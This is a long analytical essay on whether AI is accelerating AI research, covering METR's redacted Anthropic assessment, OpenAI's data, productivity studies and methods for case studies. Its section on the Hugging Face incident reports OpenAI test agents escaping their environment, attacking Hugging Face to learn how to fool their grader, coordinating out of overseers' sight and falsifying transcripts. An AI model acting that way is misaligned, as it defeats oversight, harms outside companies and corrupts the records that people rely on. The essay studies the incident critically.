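More computing power is the most obvious rival explanation, because models usually improve when companies train them with more of it. METR says it is confident that this did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power was already growing before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the old pace. If a tenfold increase each year had always added eight points a year to the index, it would still be adding eight points now, and something else would have to account for the extra 14. Computing power could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR had the figures for each area of training and found that it hadn't.

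This rules out one cause, but several others remain possible. Anthropic's researchers might have had better ideas, or found an area where progress was temporarily easy. When the company introduced Mythos in spring 2026, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said that the AI available then had not helped significantly. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. It thinks AI's contribution has grown since then and guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae notes METR's uncertainty about that number.

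The public evidence for the 80% figure is thin. Anthropic staff told METR that AI was helping them a great deal, mostly as an assistant and seldom by doing research on its own. METR considers the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but hard to interpret. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's main reasons for giving AI most of the credit are among the material that Anthropic removed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report.

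If other causes produced much of the acceleration in late 2025 and AI produces 80% of it now, then either total acceleration has kept rising or the other causes faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. Both are possible, since METR did see some rates still rising, and a new training method can bring large gains for a few months and then run out. A straight line through a year of index scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

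METR's central guesses are that progress at Anthropic is twice as fast as before and that AI supplies 80% of the increase. If both are right, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore makes its research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be today, rather than twice as fast. The table gives the same calculation for other values, assuming for simplicity that AI contributed nothing before October 2025.

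| Pace compared with before | AI causes 50% of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

Every value in the table would have been remarkable in 2024, and most of them are below two.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The public version keeps the conclusions, the AECI trend and a table of which kinds of evidence are missing. Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI and METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says it saw no evidence that a lack of new methods, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It also says that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and that it is not confident in its current view. The public version does not show what caused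 those changes.

In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that a "roadmap for others to go faster" would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He thinks the company made the right call but says it is still weighing the pros and cons. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands relative to its safety policy.

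The "roadmap" Anthropic is protecting must be more specific than the fact that agents can help with research, which every large AI company already knows. It could be a way of organizing work around agents, which would support METR's conclusion about AI, or a training technique that people thought of, which would count against that conclusion. The public can't tell which it is, and the two would lead to very different forecasts.

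Mother Jones quotes one skeptic of the intelligence explosion who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and mentions others who doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account while it depends on the company for access. Cotra finds the conclusions convincing but also wants far more concrete evidence made public. Mowshowitz would like Congress to demand the full version. For now, as METR acknowledges, people have to trust its judgment. METR had no commercial reason to exaggerate, and most of those who worked on the project ended up agreeing that the pace had roughly doubled, although they disagreed about some of the evidence. This makes METR's judgment stronger evidence than a company's own claim, though weaker than data that a critic could reanalyze.

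METR has published one disagreement with Anthropic. In August the company released a report on the risks of its models, and METR compared the public version with a private one and with internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and KSL quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time. In May, reviewing an earlier risk report, METR had similarly written that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

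The threshold matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. In Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, "dramatic acceleration" means progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition, and Cotra thinks it already has. The estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is consistent with either view. Because the policy compares progress with the *fastest* earlier rate, the doubt about Anthropic's slow early years matters more.

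### OpenAI's smaller change

Later in November OpenAI published data on its own research, which Mother Jones calls richer than the Anthropic report. On an index similar to AECI, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models improve. Yet its researchers evidently find AI valuable, since many employees use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. At $20,000 a day, that would be $5 million per person in a working year. These figures are based on customer prices, which are higher than OpenAI's own costs, so the company spends less than that, but it could have sold the computing power or used it for experiments.

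The companies may differ. Anthropic might have better internal models or have reorganized its research around them sooner. It may also have been catching up, since a company that starts behind can adopt methods its rivals have already proved. Catching up would raise Anthropic's pace for a while without moving the industry's frontier. Epoch AI's public index fits this explanation, because the best released models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to Anthropic's old pace. But released models lag behind internal ones, so the index might not yet show a recent acceleration.

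Some of the gap could come from how the companies measure progress. Both report a ratio, which depends on the starting rate. A company that went from 15 points a year to 29 would report an acceleration of 1.9, while one that went from 24 to 29 would report 1.2, although both would now be improving equally fast. The two indexes may also contain different tests, and if a company trains its models on tasks resembling its own tests, its index will rise faster than its models' general ability.

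AI could be helping OpenAI's researchers substantially even if progress there sped up only a little. Keeping the same pace takes more effort as ideas get harder to find, and AI could be supplying that extra effort. OpenAI's result is therefore decent evidence against a runaway loop there, but weak evidence about how much its researchers rely on AI.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

One way to measure AI's effect is to ask researchers how much faster they work with it. In October, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had said about six times. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into them.

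METR has more reason than most to be wary of people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them. In 2025 its researcher Joel Becker and his colleagues ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether each task allowed AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. After finishing, they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

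For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the programmers predicted 76 minutes with it, took 119, and afterwards thought it had saved them 20. The trial was small, it used early-2025 tools, and the programmers knew their projects so well that they had unusually little to gain. It doesn't measure how useful the AI of late 2026 is, but it shows that skilled people can get even the direction of the effect wrong straight after doing the work. They overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce the twelvefold figure only to eightfold, but nobody knows how large the error is when people feel 12 times as fast.

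One cause of inflated answers is that AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher who makes a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours is 12 times as fast at that task. But if she would never have bothered with the chart before, she has gained only the value of one unimportant chart. METR (2026) tried to address this in a survey on AI use by asking separately how much AI increased people's speed and how much it increased the value of what they produced. These questions are better, but they still rely on people's ability to imagine the same month without AI.

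Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for Anthropic's earlier claim that AI had made its staff four times as productive. Under this meaning, Anthropic should be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but technical employees who all did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author found that very unlikely and wrote that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten his timelines. By this standard, a 12-fold gain sounds extraordinary. The growth from about four to six to 12 within a year may be more informative than any single figure, because a constant exaggeration would cancel out, but the questions and respondents were not the same each time.

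Repeating the randomized trial has become difficult. For a second study that began in August 2025, METR enlisted ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates a change of only 4% for the new recruits, with a confidence interval that includes zero. METR nonetheless believes that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, because those who gain most from AI were less likely to take part or to submit the tasks it helps with most. This can bias the result substantially. If AI cut the time for half of all tasks by 60% and did nothing for the rest, the true saving would be 30%, but a trial would find no effect if programmers withheld every task that AI speeds up because they refused to do it without AI. METR is now changing the trial's design.

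Records of output avoid both the guesswork and the refusals. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put that figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that researchers' total output had more than doubled. In a simple model where code has a weight of one third in research and everything else stays the same, eight times the code doubles output. This assumes that each line is worth as much as before. If half of the new code is padding, output in the same model rises to only 1.6 times its earlier level. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that only Claude has checked his mathematics.

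### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Cotra worked backward from METR's estimate to what it implies for researchers. Models improve through better methods and because companies train with more computing power each year. If methods account for 60% of normal progress and computing power continues to grow as before, methods must improve about 2.7 times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments is fixed, labor has to increase by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times at this stage, then raises her estimate to roughly ten because a company that has been moving faster for months has already used up the easier ideas.

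She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside, and points out that it agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold figure from the Slack polls, though the agreement is less impressive than it looks. The table shows how much labor must increase to double overall progress under different assumptions about the two steps, before her adjustment for harder ideas.

| Share of normal progress that comes from better methods | Labor matters twice as much as experiments | They matter equally | Experiments matter twice as much |
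|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 times | 5 times | 11 times |
| 60% | 4 times | 7 times | 19 times |
| 50% | 5 times | 9 times | 27 times |

Nobody has measured either assumption well, so any value from three to 27 would have been consistent with METR's result. Agreement with a poll that METR considers very weak adds little evidence.

The same reasoning can also be run in reverse, from workers' productivity to the overall speedup. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier analysis, starts from the judgment that AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast. Because engineering is only part of the labor, the same steps give an overall speedup of between 1.15 and 1.2. Kwa's doubling of researchers' output would likewise give an overall speedup of about 1.25, using 60% and equal weights. Someone who is sure that AI hasn't made researchers anywhere near ten times as productive should therefore conclude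 that METR has overstated either the acceleration or AI's share of it, but the arithmetic is also consistent with trusting METR and concluding that researchers are that much more productive.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that many readers treated as one. He greatly revised his view of when AI will automate AI research, because AI is better at it and improving faster than he had realized, but only moderately revised his view of whether an explosion will follow. He takes the report to suggest that a better model adds much more to research labor than he had thought. A large speedup has apparently happened, which is evidence against the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent one. But chips could still become the limit later, and some new methods may work only in ever larger models.

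Davidson also argues against skeptics that if AI did not cause the faster progress, then progress must have become easier to achieve for a given amount of effort, which would also strengthen the feedback loop. This holds only if progress stays easier. A new area of training that offered quick gains for a year and then ran out of them would not strengthen the loop.

The nine economists' condition offers a rough test of the distinction. For the loop to sustain itself, each point on the capabilities index has to raise research effort by about 15%, or by about 7.5% on the fastest estimate of progress in software. If labor at Anthropic became ten times as productive over the past year's 29-point gain, its productivity rose by about 8% per point, assuming that Anthropic's points are comparable with Epoch's. But with the equal weights that Cotra gives labor and experiments, research effort rose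 by only about 4% per point, below both thresholds. So on her estimate, AI could have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic without yet starting a process that would keep accelerating by itself. The inputs are too uncertain to rule out that such a process has started, and the gain per point could grow as agents take on whole projects.

### Who changed their minds

Cotra considers the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She writes that a naive extrapolation, in which each improvement speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. The report was the largest single reason Kokotajlo's group moved its forecasts to 2027. Mother Jones quotes him as "scared, sad, and angry". Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there is a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people,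 or of someone overthrowing the government. Mother Jones describes his view as an outlier even among people who worry about AI, and does not say how much of it came from METR's findings.

Mowshowitz barely changed his views, because he already believed most of it. He was more surprised that METR was surprised. METR had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, since progress tends to get harder and depends on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Skeptics didn't change their views much either. They point out that recent gains came with huge increases in money and chips, which may not continue, and that effects on real work are harder to find than effects on tests. They could now cite figures from a second company, OpenAI.

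People who reason correctly can end up this far apart after reading the same report. Suppose METR was four times as likely to reach its conclusion if AI really is doubling the pace of research as it would be if AI is not. A reader who had thought the doubling 50% likely should now think it 80% likely. A reader who had thought it 5% likely should now think it about 17% likely, which in conversation will sound like no change. If the second reader also gives redacted evidence less weight, and so uses a ratio of 1.5 instead of four, she ends up at 7%.

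Their starting points depend on beliefs that the report hardly addresses. People who expect an explosion mostly think that progress on checkable tasks carries over to judgment and planning, that agents can make up for a shortage of experiments, and that a benchmark index measures something close to general ability. Skeptics doubt one or more of these. Some readers had already concluded from Naam's comparison of tests with company records that such an index reveals little about real research, and they find a steeper line on Anthropic's version of it just as uninformative.

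The number of alarmed experts should not count for much in itself. Cotra works at METR, is married to Christiano, and thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her essay. These people know the subject well and may be right, but they were reacting to the same report and discussing it with one another, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than several separate investigations would be.

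## Which case studies would help, and what each could show

METR's assessment of Anthropic covers one company over about a year, and readers drew very different conclusions from it. Further close studies of single companies, projects and accidents could narrow the disagreement, but only where people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one would predict different findings.

### What a single case can prove

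Bent Flyvbjerg argues in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006) that, contrary to a common objection, people can generalize from a single case. He gives an example from occupational medicine, in which a clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. It picked one workplace that followed all the safety rules instead of sampling many. If workers there had brain damage, workers in less careful places probably had it too.

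The equivalent for AI research would be a company with the newest models, plenty of chips and staff who are keen to use agents. If AI doesn't speed up research there, it probably doesn't anywhere. But if it does, we learn much less about other companies.

Alexander George and Andrew Bennett, in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005), think case studies are better at showing whether and how a cause mattered than how much it mattered. They recommend tracing each step between the supposed cause and its effect. If agents sped up a project, its records should show certain waits getting shorter after the agents arrived. If the waits got shorter a month before the agents arrived, something else shortened them.

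How far a finding should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was under each account. Suppose an investigator discovers that agents chose the experiments behind a company's last three improvements. Suppose also that the chance of this discovery is 80% if takeoff will be fast and 40% if it will be slow. For a reader who had put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%, the calculation is:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 = 46%

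If the investigator finds that people chose the experiments, the same reader should lower their estimate to 12.5%. A finding that is equally likely under both accounts shouldn't change anyone's estimate, however dramatic it sounds.

Changes of this size matter in the actual debate. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Two independent findings like the one in the example would move Erdil's estimate to 50%. But two findings from the same company often have the same cause, and then the second adds little.

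The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four kinds of evidence in his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). The table illustrates them with invented probabilities, again for a reader who starts at 30%.

| Kind of test | Chance of the finding if takeoff is fast | Chance if it is slow | Belief in fast takeoff if found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | 34% | 26% |
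| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 87% | 23% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 89% | 2% |

A theory must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. Smoking-gun evidence nearly proves a theory, but its absence does little to weaken it. One example for an intelligence explosion would be a company whose software improves ever faster without added staff or chips. Figures on how much code AI writes are straw-in-the-wind evidence, too weak to settle the question, because both sides expect them to rise.

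People will disagree about the probabilities too, but they can at least write them down before the investigator starts, so that nobody can decide afterwards that they had expected the result all along.

### Why the dull cases have to be included

Suppose a company runs 100 research projects with AI agents, and 20 of the projects finish in half the planned time. Agents planned the work in 15 of those 20. An investigator who studies only the 20 fast projects might conclude that projects go faster when agents plan them. But if agents also planned 60 of the other 80, they planned 75% of the projects in both groups, so the comparison gives no evidence that agent planning made projects faster.

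Reports about AI research are prone to selection bias. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. Studies of accidents have a similar problem, because investigators hear about the accidents that did damage and may not hear about the others.

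Choosing cases by their outcomes causes the problem, so the remedy is to draw them from a complete list, ideally before anyone knows how they turned out. This means also studying projects where agents made no difference and alarms that came to nothing. The clinic in Flyvbjerg's example chose its workplace deliberately, but it did so based on the conditions there, not the workers' health.

### Two research questions and six days

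Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI on research that no computer can score. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing credit, and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

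The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The group's median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30%.

The logs show where the research went wrong. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after quick tests on small data sets that were often hand-picked or artificial. An AI reviewer supplied by the researchers rejected every draft and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and each spent less than half of the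 $3,000.

A weak agent program might have caused these failures, so the team repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all of it in just over two days. It found realistic data but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

Two questions is a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They disclose this, and they released the reviews so that others could check their reading. The study also had no human comparison. The original authors spent months on their papers, and a capable researcher new to the subject might also have failed in six days. But the agents probably wouldn't have succeeded with more time alone, since they weren't using the resources they had.

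The result should change people's views on takeoff only a little, because someone who expects AI to take over research in 2027 could easily expect the models of mid-2026 to fail. If the chance of failure was 70% assuming fast takeoff and 90% assuming slow takeoff, a 30% belief in fast takeoff falls to 25%. A pass would have raised it to 56%, so the test is well worth repeating. Kirgis and colleagues plan to do so with more papers and newer models.

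They also say they don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research. Staff at Anthropic told METR that they used AI mostly as an assistant. A company could double its pace by using AI this way even if its agents kept failing every shadow evaluation.

### Is mathematics a preview?

In July 2025 the best AI solved about 5% of Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In the meantime Epoch AI had corrected Tier 4 and cut it from 50 problems to 43. The scores therefore aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

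This evidence is better than a list of famous proofs, because Epoch AI chose the problems without knowing which ones AI would solve. Companies announce their successes, but no one publishes a list of the problems their models failed to solve. Mother Jones reports, for example, that a mathematician at Anthropic claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, but there is no published list of Claude's failures to compare it with. Still, some of the announced results are clearly important. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points. Kucharski's *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who would have recommended the paper reporting the result to a top journal "without any hesitation".

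Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI research to go the same way as math. He says AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. Earlier in 2026, he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away.

Toby Ord thinks people are reading too much into AI's proofs. His argument in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* starts from the number of mathematical statements that would fit on one line of a journal. They outnumber the particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that needed only a microsecond for each proof would get nowhere without a way to find the few worth proving. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do this, or that it can open a new field as Descartes did when he joined geometry to arithmetic. He adds that nobody has a good test of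 the ability, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that AI lacks it.

Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, referring to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim. He also thinks AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, and they value a proof partly for the ideas it leads to, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. If that is right, a tireless reader of the existing literature could make major advances without any new theory.

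A second objection is that a mathematical problem comes with a standard of success, whereas someone has to define what counts as better AI. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, discusses Cindy Wu's comment that most of the work is turning fuzzy goals into measures that AI can't game. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and that others would be easy to add, such as how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also mentions a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering and from artificial text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

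These are fair answers for initial training, where one number captures much of what companies want, but they don't address the failures in the shadow evaluations. The agents there were working on a question that experts thought worth asking, so the missing skill Ord describes wasn't the obstacle. They still couldn't decide what evidence would answer the question or when to drop an idea, and no score could settle either decision. The history of astronomy gives another reason for doubt. Patel recounts in *Terence Tao* that Copernicus's model of the planets was less accurate than Ptolemy's, which it eventually replaced. A search that kept only higher-scoring models would have rejected Copernicus's.

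People have also looked to mathematics before for a preview of what AI will be able to do. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson said it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now thinks he was right.

Even if AI improves at AI research the way it did at mathematics, that wouldn't establish that an intelligence explosion comes next. As Noahpinion notes, nobody counts AI's rapid climb in mathematics as an intelligence explosion. Steady progress can produce a jump like the one on FrontierMath. If a model's ability rises at a constant rate and its score follows the usual S-shaped curve, a model that climbs from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months will go from 20% to 80% in only about six. Mathematics is good evidence that AI can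 go from poor to excellent at a kind of research within a year or two when the answers are checkable, and Patel is right to take that seriously. But it provides no evidence about whether research then keeps accelerating.

### What the Hugging Face investigations corrected

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking problems escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face published a 23-page account that month of what happened on its own servers during the attack, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 26 August, OpenAI released its technical report, and three researchers from METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page investigation.

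*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. In fact, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of meeting on an unauthorized message board, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also read their logs and fail them for cheating.

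The difference matters for prevention, because a company could protect itself by guarding the answers better if agents wanted them. The records suggest that impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken in the intended way. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%.

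The reports corrected other details too. About 700 agents joined the attack, not the one or two assumed in earlier accounts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer and found evidence three days later that its own agents were responsible. An alert on 27 June had already led staff to agents using a message board, but they decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

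Wijk and his colleagues also had to correct themselves. They started with about 80 agent transcripts and submitted a revised report once they had about 285. OpenAI then calculated that those transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity and invited the researchers back to study a much larger set. With about 1,300 transcripts, which covered more than 90%, they could see how the agents had organized themselves. They also discovered that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Dramatic cases attract early explanations, and the early explanations of this one were based on whichever records came first. Dubach sensibly points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes aren't a failure of reporting as long as each correction is public and dated.

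The investigation had serious limits. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke to nine of its staff in some depth and couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI limited them almost entirely to one week of a two-month episode, so they didn't study how training produced the behavior or how the agents later broke into OpenAI's systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks that break-in was probably the more important event, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

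The records were also far too long for three people to read, so they spent roughly $400,000 worth of credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, analyze them. Wijk called the model "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it deliberately misled them, though they saw no sign of this.

The incident's main lessons are about control, but it also bears on Naam's doubt that large numbers of agents help much with hard problems. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and together they reached goals that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent would probably have missed. They also duplicated work and got into conflicts. The AI that summarized the logs may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was, so this is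 only modest evidence against Naam, and it can't show how fast takeoff will be.

### Szilard, Asilomar and early warnings

People who want immediate action on AI often cite scientists who acted early on other dangers. In 2015 Katja Grace investigated two of these cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

The physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, 11 years before the first atomic bomb, and had the British government keep the patent secret. Grace found that the patent didn't keep the science from others or get the military interested. Szilard had more success in 1939, when he persuaded several physicists to hold back their results. Then Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and published, and several countries started weapons programs. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this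 may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

The case is good evidence that someone can foresee a dangerous technology a decade ahead, but much weaker evidence that acting on the warning works. It also shows how one refusal can undo a voluntary agreement.

In 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Many laboratories had already paused the riskiest ones. The US government issued rules the next year and relaxed them later, as the danger seemed smaller than people had feared. No disaster followed, but we would expect that whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. The scientists were also discussing experiments they could already do, and few of them stood to lose much money by waiting, whereas an AI company that has borrowed billions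 for chips would find it harder to pause.

Both stories also have the selection problem. We remember Szilard because the bomb was built. A scientist who spent the 1930s warning about a weapon that nobody managed to build would be just as relevant to how seriously we should take early warnings, but much harder to find.

### The studies nobody has done

Six more kinds of case study would help. The last three are mainly about how AI spreads and whether people can control it, and only indirectly about the speed of takeoff.

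| Study | Question | Records needed, and who holds them | Expected if takeoff will be fast | Expected if it will be slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams randomly given older models | How much does a better model add to research? | Each team's results over several months; AI companies | A large gap that widens with each generation | A small or constant gap |
| Research with a fixed supply of chips | Can more thinking make up for fewer experiments? | Chip use, staff and software efficiency; AI companies | Each doubling of efficiency comes sooner | Each doubling takes longer |
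| Full history of one model | Who had the ideas, and what did the project wait for? | Messages, code, training logs and interviews; the developer | Agents supply most ideas and little waits for people | Human decisions and long training runs take most of the time |
| Firms that gave up on AI | Was the obstacle the AI or the organization? | Abandoned projects and staff accounts; ordinary firms and their suppliers | A newer model removes the obstacle | The obstacle remains with any model |
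| Near misses | How much time separates the first warning from serious harm? | Alerts, including those that staff dismissed; AI companies and their customers | Weeks, and falling | Years, with time to fix each fault |
| Places that regulated early | Can rules keep up with the technology? | Incidents, enforcement and release dates; regulators, courts and companies | Rules are out of date when they take effect | Regulators learn from experience and revise them |

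The trial with older models looks like the best place to start. The nine economists calculated that each point on the capabilities index must raise research effort by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself. If half the teams used a model four points behind, the other half would have to do about 75% more research to meet that threshold. If output normally varies by about 50% from team to team, the company would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large with eight or nine teams in each group. To have the same chance of detecting a 30% gap, it would need about 45 teams in each group.

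Staff might resist, as programmers did in METR's second trial. The teams would also have to keep their discoveries to themselves for a while. Otherwise, teams with the older model would benefit from discoveries made with the new one, and the gap would look too small.

In 2025 Ho and Whitfill argued that the debate over a software explosion needs experiments. The strictest one would hold a whole group's staff and chips constant and measure how quickly its software improves, which goes further than the economists' proposal to vary both at random. But this might take too long. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With the two sets of values used earlier for λ and β, three doublings take about 16 months if progress is accelerating and 21 if it is slowing. By the time the difference was clear, a takeoff that began in 2027 could be well under way. Experiments on small models would be quicker,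 but some methods work only in large ones.

A full history of one model would explain what the aggregate numbers leave out. Investigators could trace who proposed each of its ten most valuable improvements, who tested it and what delayed it. If a model takes 26 weeks to develop, and the final training run and safety tests take 12 of them, development would be only about 2.2 times as fast even if agents did everything else instantly. Sarma and colleagues have already asked for some of the necessary records. The investigators should choose the model before its release, so that the company can't pick the one that makes it look best.

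Firms that gave up on AI are easy to miss because they rarely announce it. A supplier's customer list would provide a fair sample. If firms that failed with a 2025 model succeed with a 2027 model without reorganizing, that would seriously weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow adoption. Another failure for the same reasons would support the theory, at least for ordinary firms.

According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that independent researchers investigate incidents to establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehavior and whether the planned fixes would address the causes. A full investigation might take weeks or months, so smaller ones could publish the basic facts sooner. Near misses should be investigated too. At OpenAI, two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the height of the attack, but one interval can't show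 a trend. Investigators would also need to know how many similar alerts weren't followed by an incident and how many agents were running at the time.

Companies will object that these records contain trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in The Indian Express, replies that safety experts get access to nuclear plants and aircraft, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress, wants to make reporting mandatory because he currently can't tell whether the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented.

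Early regulation is the hardest of the six to study. Companies often sell the same model everywhere, so a strict rule in one place can protect people in another. Places that regulate early also differ from the rest in many other ways. A reporting law raises the number of known incidents as soon as it takes effect, so a place can look more dangerous just because it started counting them. A fair comparison would have to use harms that become known even without a reporting law, such as successful attacks on outside companies.

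## Deciding before the evidence is in

The studies that could narrow the argument about takeoff would take months or years, and most of them haven't started. Governments have to choose policies in the meantime, even if they choose to do nothing yet. The International AI Safety Report, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, calls this problem the evidence dilemma. Its first edition, published in January 2025, warned that measures based on thin evidence could prove useless or unnecessary, but that waiting for strong evidence could leave society unprepared, especially if AI's abilities made a sudden leap. The second edition, as quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026), lists "entrenching ineffective interventions" as one danger of acting too early, since a hasty rule can stay in force long after people have seen that it doesn't work.

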